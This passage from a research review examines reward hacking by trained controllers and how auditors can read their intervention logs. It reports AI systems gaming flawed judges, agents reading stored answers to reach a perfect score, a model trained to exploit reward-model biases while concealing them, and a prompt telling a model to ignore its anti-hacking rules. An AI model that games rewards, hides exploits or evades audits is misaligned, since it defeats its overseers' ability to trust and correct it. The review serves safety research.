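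Developers can also remove actions they recognise as exploits, though the controller may find substitutes, as FSRL's adapter did for style features. With text prompts, developers can delete the sentences that describe a hack. Biddulph and colleagues (*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, 2026) did this with prompts that GEPA had written for deliberately flawed rewards. Hacking fell, but in a few cases the remaining sentences still encouraged it indirectly. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two of their runs, another pattern took over, 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. Removing known exploits is therefore useful mainly when developers test again afterwards.

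Independent tests work with every interface, and they can be independent by using new problems or a different evaluator. New problems reveal whether a controller has memorised its training cases. But if the same judge scores them, as the shared classifier does in Control Reinforcement Learning, they don't reveal a weakness in the judge. Stock phrases that raise a judge's scores on old contracts will also raise them on new ones. Detecting this requires a different evaluator, and a second language model may still share the first one's bias towards long or confident answers.

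The evidence from held-out problems can also rest on few cases. In Wahi's largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out cases.

A check that takes less work is to include a problem whose reference answer is deliberately wrong, so that a system can pass it only by cheating. Wahi discovered the value of this by accident, when some agents scored 100 per cent on a set of 47 contract cases that included an impossible one. They had read answers stored on the same computer, and without that access the score was 68.1 per cent. An impossible case detects leaked answers but would not have caught the stock phrases.

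The table summarises the main limits available for each interface and how hacking can get past them.

| Interface | Main limits | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | KL penalty, cap on the biases | Common exploits, and small shifts that add up over a long answer |
| Text prompt | KL penalty on a trained writer, edit limits, deleted sentences | Short instructions with large effects |
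| Soft prompt | KL penalty on the answers | No readable part to remove |
| Steering vector | Cap on the coefficient or on the resulting activation | Strength is a poor measure of the effect on behaviour |
| SAE feature | Barred features, cap on the coefficient | Other features can take the place of barred ones |

### Steering a model away from hacking

The same interfaces can also defend against reward hacking. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, steered Qwen3.5-27B while it worked on programming tasks with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating. They found one steering direction by comparing the model's activations when it planned a hack and when it declined to. They trained another to make sentences that reject hacking more likely.

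Some of their interventions add a constant vector. Others cap the activation itself, which is different from capping a coefficient. For a direction v of length 1 and a threshold τ, the rule is

x′ = x − max(0, v · x − τ) v

If v = (1, 0) and τ = 1, the state (3, 2) becomes (1, 2), while (0.5, 2) stays the same. The intervention therefore changes the state only when its component in the hacking direction exceeds τ. The table gives selected results in per cent and includes the original, uncorrupted tasks as a check on ability.

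| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Average-difference direction, capped at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Average-difference direction, capped at −12 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Trained vector, added with strength 16 | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Written rules against hacking | 2 | 78 | 77 |

These interventions greatly reduced hacking without a clear loss of ability, but so did a plain text prompt. Each figure comes from 30 tasks with two attempts each, so the difference between 0 and 2 per cent is a single attempt. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are more fragile than steering. When the user's message told the model to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests, most of the prompt's benefit disappeared. They did not report trying the same attack on the steered models, so this doesn't show that steering is more robust.

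The average-difference direction also worked outside programming, though less well. On 309 other prompts that invited reward hacking, it cut the rate of reward hacking from 42 to 28 per cent. A vector trained with different target sentences cut the rate to 6 per cent, but the share of broken answers rose from 4 to 11 per cent.

These interventions were fixed and applied to a model that was no longer training. They show that a steering direction can reduce hacking, but not that it would keep doing so while a controller is being trained on a flawed reward. A controller that chooses its own vectors might learn to push activations back towards hacking, or find an exploit that doesn't use the blocked direction.

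### Comparisons nobody has made

*Steering RL Training* notes that researchers have studied interventions during reinforcement learning less than interventions during supervised fine-tuning. There is even less evidence on controllers. Text prompts have the most evidence, but much of it comes from prompt search rather than trained policies. The evidence for SAE features comes mainly from FSRL and Control Reinforcement Learning, and the only evidence for token control is the single observation about CoLA.

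No controlled study of soft prompts or steering vectors trained on rewards has tracked both the proxy and an independent measure of quality during training. Nor has any study trained all five kinds of controller against the same flawed judge. Lyu and colleagues' method would suit this comparison because it uses judges with known flaws and a separate correctness check hidden from the policy.

Two judges would be enough to test the common view that a narrow interface is inherently safer. One would sometimes accept broken text, and the other would overrate certain phrases. If the common view is right, a controller limited to one SAE feature per token should hack both judges less than a text controller does. If it matters more which judge errors each interface can exploit, the SAE controller should be the first to exploit the judge that accepts broken text, and the text controller should be the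 first to exploit the judge that overrates certain phrases.

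## What an auditor can learn from the controller's record

An optimiser revised the prompt of Wahi's contract-review system and made it open every explanation with stock phrases. Anyone who read the revised prompt could have spotted the instruction, but a soft prompt with the same effect would have appeared in the intervention log only as numbers.

How much an auditor can learn from a log depends on whether a person can read each action, whether any label it has matches what it does, whether anyone can predict how it will change the answer, and whether an auditor can check thousands of actions. A readable log can still mislead an auditor, though papers often call an interface interpretable because people can read its actions.

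The table gives an example log entry for each interface on the baker's problem. The base model is Gemma 2 2B, the answer is 200 tokens long, and the numbers in the vectors are invented.

| Interface | Log entry | Entries per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | After "48": +1.3 on the minus sign, +0.8 on "rolls" | 200 |
| Text prompt | "Find how many rolls there were, then subtract the ones sold." | 1 |
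| Soft prompt | 0.021, −0.134, 0.007 … (46,080 numbers) | 1, or 1 for the whole task |
| Steering vector | After "48", layer 12: 0.3, −1.1, 0.8 … (2,304 numbers) | 1 to 200 |
| SAE feature | After "48", layer 20: feature 7708, "mathematical operations and expressions in various forms", strength 50 | 200 |

### Tokens and written prompts

The token entry needs no label, because the action is a change to the probability of a named token. An auditor can also calculate the immediate effect exactly from the softmax. In the earlier example, the probability of the minus sign rises from 30 to 58 per cent. The effect on the rest of the answer is harder to predict. The entry doesn't show that a minus sign leads to 18 four times in five, and an auditor could only learn this by having the base model finish the solution many times.

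The ordinary meaning of a written prompt serves as its label. Unlike RLPrompt's gibberish, most prompts from recent controllers are easy to read, but models don't always respond to what a prompt means. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2022) wrote more than 30 prompts for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some were sensible instructions, while others were irrelevant or deliberately misleading. Models, even one with 175 billion parameters, often learned the task just as fast with the irrelevant or misleading ones.

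Current models follow instructions much better than earlier ones, but they also react to parts of a prompt that aren't instructions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number until they added a line of code to the system prompt that defined a reward for even numbers. It then almost always gave an even number, although nobody had told it to seek the reward. They note that this behaviour is brittle.

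A careful reader might have guessed the effect of that line, but in another case the prompt gave almost no clue. Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English messages in other languages. One message that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian, even after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They eventually found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

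Access to the model's internals may not make such effects easier to predict. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help predict if an edit to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read activations did not improve predictions over the transcript alone (cited in Bazzani and Mossing, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

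Running the model again is more reliable, and it's easy with text because an auditor can delete an instruction such as "then subtract the ones sold" and compare the answers. If the instruction raises the success rate from 25 to 80 per cent, 50 attempts with it and 50 without are plenty to detect the difference. A prompt hygiene score like PrefPO's doesn't measure how an instruction affects the answers.

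### Soft prompts that resemble unrelated text

Zhang and colleagues learned little from looking up the word nearest to each vector of a soft prompt. An older result shows that this method can fail even when it produces a fluent sentence.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Waywardness*, chose an arbitrary text, took its matrix of word embeddings T, and trained a soft prompt P to minimise

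task loss(P) + γ · distance(P, T)

One term of the training loss makes the soft prompt solve the task, and the other pulls its vectors towards chosen words. Training with both terms could produce soft prompts whose nearest words described a different or even contradictory task, with accuracy within 2 per cent of the best soft prompt of the same length. In larger models, the soft prompts could lie even closer to the unrelated text with a smaller drop in accuracy.

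A soft prompt for the baker's problem might therefore decode to "translate this sentence into French" and still make the model subtract. The result also suggests that trying to make soft prompts readable by rewarding closeness to real words could produce a sensible sentence in the log that doesn't describe what the prompt does.

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces InSPEcT, a method that runs the soft prompt through the model and copies the resulting activations into a second run, in which the model has to describe a task. InSPEcT therefore interprets the vectors together instead of matching them to words one at a time. The descriptions were often accurate and became more faithful as the soft prompt got better at its task. A longer version of the method also revealed biases in the soft prompts that correlated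 with biased predictions.

The evidence that InSPEcT works comes from soft prompts that do the real task well, but auditors may be most interested in a soft prompt that scores well on a flawed proxy and does the real task badly. Comparing the model's output with and without the soft prompt avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues used this comparison to discover which words their soft prompt favoured.

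### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

An auditor can also compare a steering vector with the vectors that the model uses to compute logits, a technique called the logit lens. If s is the steering vector and u is the output vector for some token, the score for that token is their cosine similarity:

(s · u) / (‖s‖ ‖u‖)

In the earlier two-number example, s is (1, 0) and the output vectors are (0, 1.5) for the full stop, (1, 1) for the minus sign and (2, −1) for "calculate". Their scores are 0, 0.71 and 0.89. The auditor correctly learns that the vector concerns calculation. But the first word on the list is "calculate", whereas the vector makes the model write a minus sign at the useful strength of 2.5.

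Sinii and colleagues applied this technique to vectors they trained on GSM8K with an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama. They took the 50 closest tokens at each layer and used another language model to sort them into themes. The list included "correctness", "precision" and "confirmation" at layer 17, and "because", "therefore" and "however" at layer 30. These words fit a model that solves problems step by step, but the closest tokens at layer 2 were programming terms and names such as "Pelosi" and "Switzerland". Sinii and colleagues suggest that the programming terms appear because code resembles mathematical notation, and the names because word problems contain them, but they did not test either explanation. They also warn that later layers can change the signal, which matters most at layer 2 because nearly all the layers come after it.

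*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a deeper problem, which is that different steering vectors can have the same effect on the output. To a first approximation, a steering vector s changes the logits by Js, where the matrix J summarises the effect of all the later layers. If Jn = 0 for some other vector n, then s and s + n have the same effect. Suppose, for example, that the later layers cancel anything added to the second coordinate of the stream. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) then lead to the same text. But if the output vector for "Paris" is (0, 1), its cosine similarity is 0 with the first vector and 0.71 with the second, so an auditor examining the second would see a reference to Paris that has no effect. In experiments with five traits and two model families, adding components perpendicular to the steering vector made no detectable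 difference to behaviour.

Cai and colleagues found that vectors trained for the same task and base model point in similar directions even when the training method changes. An auditor could therefore keep a library of vectors with known effects and compare new vectors against it. A close match would suggest what a new vector does, but a vector that matches nothing in the library could still have one of the known effects, since a perpendicular vector can improve the same task.

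An auditor who interprets the controller's record correctly still may not be able to predict the effect of steering. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that this effect varies substantially between concepts, prompt templates, datasets and layers.

### Models that describe activations

Researchers have also trained language models to describe vectors in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train one that takes a vector and a question about it, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token with activation h after the second layer, and the method adds the vector v there:

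h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The oracle learns from about a million examples, which include questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words around an activation. It exposed secrets better than earlier tools. On models trained to hint at a secret word without using it, the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. But it often guessed wrong, and it answered even when it had little evidence.

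The formula also removes a steering vector's length by dividing by ‖v‖, so the oracle receives the same input whether a controller applied the vector gently or strongly enough to garble the text. The auditor has to get the strength from the log.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced vague answers and invented details by improving the training questions and using activations from several layers. They also filtered out guesses by asking each question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight responses agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent but left only 19.4 per cent of cases with an answer. At these rates, an auditor with 1,000 vectors would get about 194 answers, about 11 of them wrong, and no answer for the other 806.

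The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describes activations without being asked questions. One model turns an activation h into a description, another turns the description back into an activation ĥ, and training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖². Researchers can also edit the descriptions to change the language model's behaviour. In one experiment, they edited a description to change a planned rhyme on "rabbit" to one on "mouse", converted both versions into activations and steered the language model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

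A description can be false and still allow good reconstruction of the activations. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 per cent of the best NLA's claims about a text's theme in that project were plausible, compared with only 28 per cent of its claims about names and 24 per cent about other details. The same paper describes an NLA trained on a smaller model, starting from deliberately false descriptions. Although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible, it recovered 68 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 per cent after a normal start. Even with the normal start, only 7.6 per cent of claims were plausible by the end of training.

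In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the autoencoder's objective allows false statements in its descriptions. A description needs enough information to identify the activation, and a false statement can supply it, much as a nickname can identify a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. That method's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at determining what the activations contained.

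Bazzani and Mossing trained directly against false claims by rewarding accurate statements. When they added the reward near the end of training, the descriptions became more accurate but less likely to mention an injected steering vector. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

### How often a description names the right concept

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez et al., 2026) tests several of these tools on steering vectors. The paper's own method trains a model to write texts that activate a given direction, so anyone can check its output by running the texts through the base model. A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each method's output and picked the vector's concept from a list of ten. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

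| What the judge read | Average-difference vectors | Vectors trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written to activate the vector | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Summary of related words (J-lens) | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| Best matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| Answers from the steered model | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| Texts from an untrained describer | 19.5 | 13.2 |

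The two best tools are clearly useful, but the task is easier than a real audit because each vector had a known concept and the judge had a list that included it. A controller trained on rewards may produce vectors that don't correspond to any single concept. For the trained vectors, which are closer to a controller's, the judge did about as well by reading what the steered model wrote.

The descriptions are weaker on exact details. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small weight changes that respond to a trigger, and used their method to interpret the direction that detects the trigger. The descriptions named the trigger 69 per cent of the time when it was a topic such as Norway, but never when it was a three-digit code. An auditor might learn from the vector in the baker's problem that it concerns subtraction, but probably not that it favours a particular number.

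An auditor could also describe the change the vector causes later in the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used NLAs to describe how the activations of secret-keeping models differed from those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most of them. The same comparison between a steered and an unsteered run would reflect the strength of the intervention as well as its direction, provided the describer doesn't rescale the difference.

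### Feature labels and steering effects

Only the SAE entry in the log pairs an internal action with an English phrase. Such a phrase is often incomplete, even as a description of when the feature is active. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model write feature descriptions from examples found in web text. A second model using those descriptions recognised 71 per cent of new passages that activated the features.

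Sorting the labels into categories adds more errors. Ferrao and colleagues compared their automatic sorting with human judgement and found correlations between 0.45 and 0.76, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This agreement was enough to show that their controller relied on style, because the difference between the groups was large, but it is much weaker evidence about any one feature.

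A feature's label can be accurate and still mislead an auditor, because the contexts in which a feature is active don't always predict the effects of steering with it. Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic reached this conclusion in *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) after steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias. They found a moderate range of strengths that changed the model's answers without doing much damage to its other abilities. But some features that seemed to concern gender bias also changed the model's bias about age. They also found a feature related to neutrality that reduced several kinds of bias.

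A later paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), used steering tests to show that ordinary labels fail to capture how features affect the text. Labels based on the words a feature promotes predicted its effects better, and combining both kinds of label worked best. The output score of Arad and colleagues is a related check.

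An auditor should treat the label "mathematical operations" for feature 7708 as a hypothesis. The auditor can test the feature's effect directly by returning to the text ending in "48", leaving the feature alone or amplifying a different one, and letting the model continue. Cho and colleagues look for such branch points, where two runs share the same text and then reach different outcomes because of the chosen feature. A large effect would show that the feature matters at that point, but not that the label correctly explains why.

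### Checking thousands of entries

A controller that acts at every token produces two million log entries over 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each. At five seconds per entry, a person would need nearly 2,800 hours to read them. Reading 10,000 short prompts at ten seconds each would take 28 hours. A fixed soft prompt or steering vector is a single entry however many answers it affects, but a person can't check it by reading it.

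An auditor can reduce the work by checking a sample of answers. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding an exploit that occurs in 1 per cent of answers, the auditor has to check about 300, assuming they recognise the exploit whenever it appears. If the log is complete but hard to read, and the auditor recognises the exploit only one time in five, the number rises to about 1,500.

When the controller chooses from a fixed list, such as tokens or SAE features, software can also count its choices and show which became more common as the reward rose. The feature labels don't need to be accurate for this, because an unexplained rise in feature 7708 is worth investigating whatever its label. Prompts vary in wording, so a language model has to group them before they can be counted, and that model may share the biases of the judge that the controller exploited.

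Describing every activation of a long text in words takes too much compute, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. Signs in the activations that a fact was invented became clearer as the window widened, until it extended beyond the invented passage. Secret words became harder to recover, because the evidence was concentrated at one token. Averaging could hide an intervention just after "48" in the same way. Bazzani and Mossing's test for invented facts also flagged about 1 per cent of descriptions of honest text, so an auditor who checked one description for each of 10,000 honest answers would get about 100 false alarms.

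### An audit that nobody has run

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the closest experiment to an audit of a controller. An AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit 47 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. The agent succeeded if it found that the model represented these habits as biases of reward models.

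Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the model's training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. Their features, including one for chocolate in recipes, revealed individual habits but not the idea that connected them. However, NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found, and the output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the habits but never reward models.

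This matters for controllers because an exploit can consist of many actions that each look harmless. But the agents were auditing a model whose weights had changed, and they had no log of interventions. There seems to be no published experiment that compares the interfaces by having people or models audit controllers from their logs.

Such an experiment would train several controllers per interface on one frozen model. Some would learn from a sound reward and others from a judge with a planted flaw, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain certain phrases. Researchers would match the controllers on how often they exploit the flaw, because a blatant exploit could otherwise make an interface look easy to audit. People and AI agents would then have a fixed amount of time to identify the flawed controllers, describe each exploit, and predict what would happen on new problems if a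 given action were removed.

Each auditor would get one of four sets of evidence: the answers alone, the log alone, both, or both with permission to rerun the model. The answers-only condition is essential because reading the steered model's output worked about as well as the best descriptions of preference-trained vectors. For SAE features and described vectors, some auditors should also get logs with shuffled labels. If they are just as confident with those labels, they are responding to plausible wording, and a readable log would give developers false reassurance.
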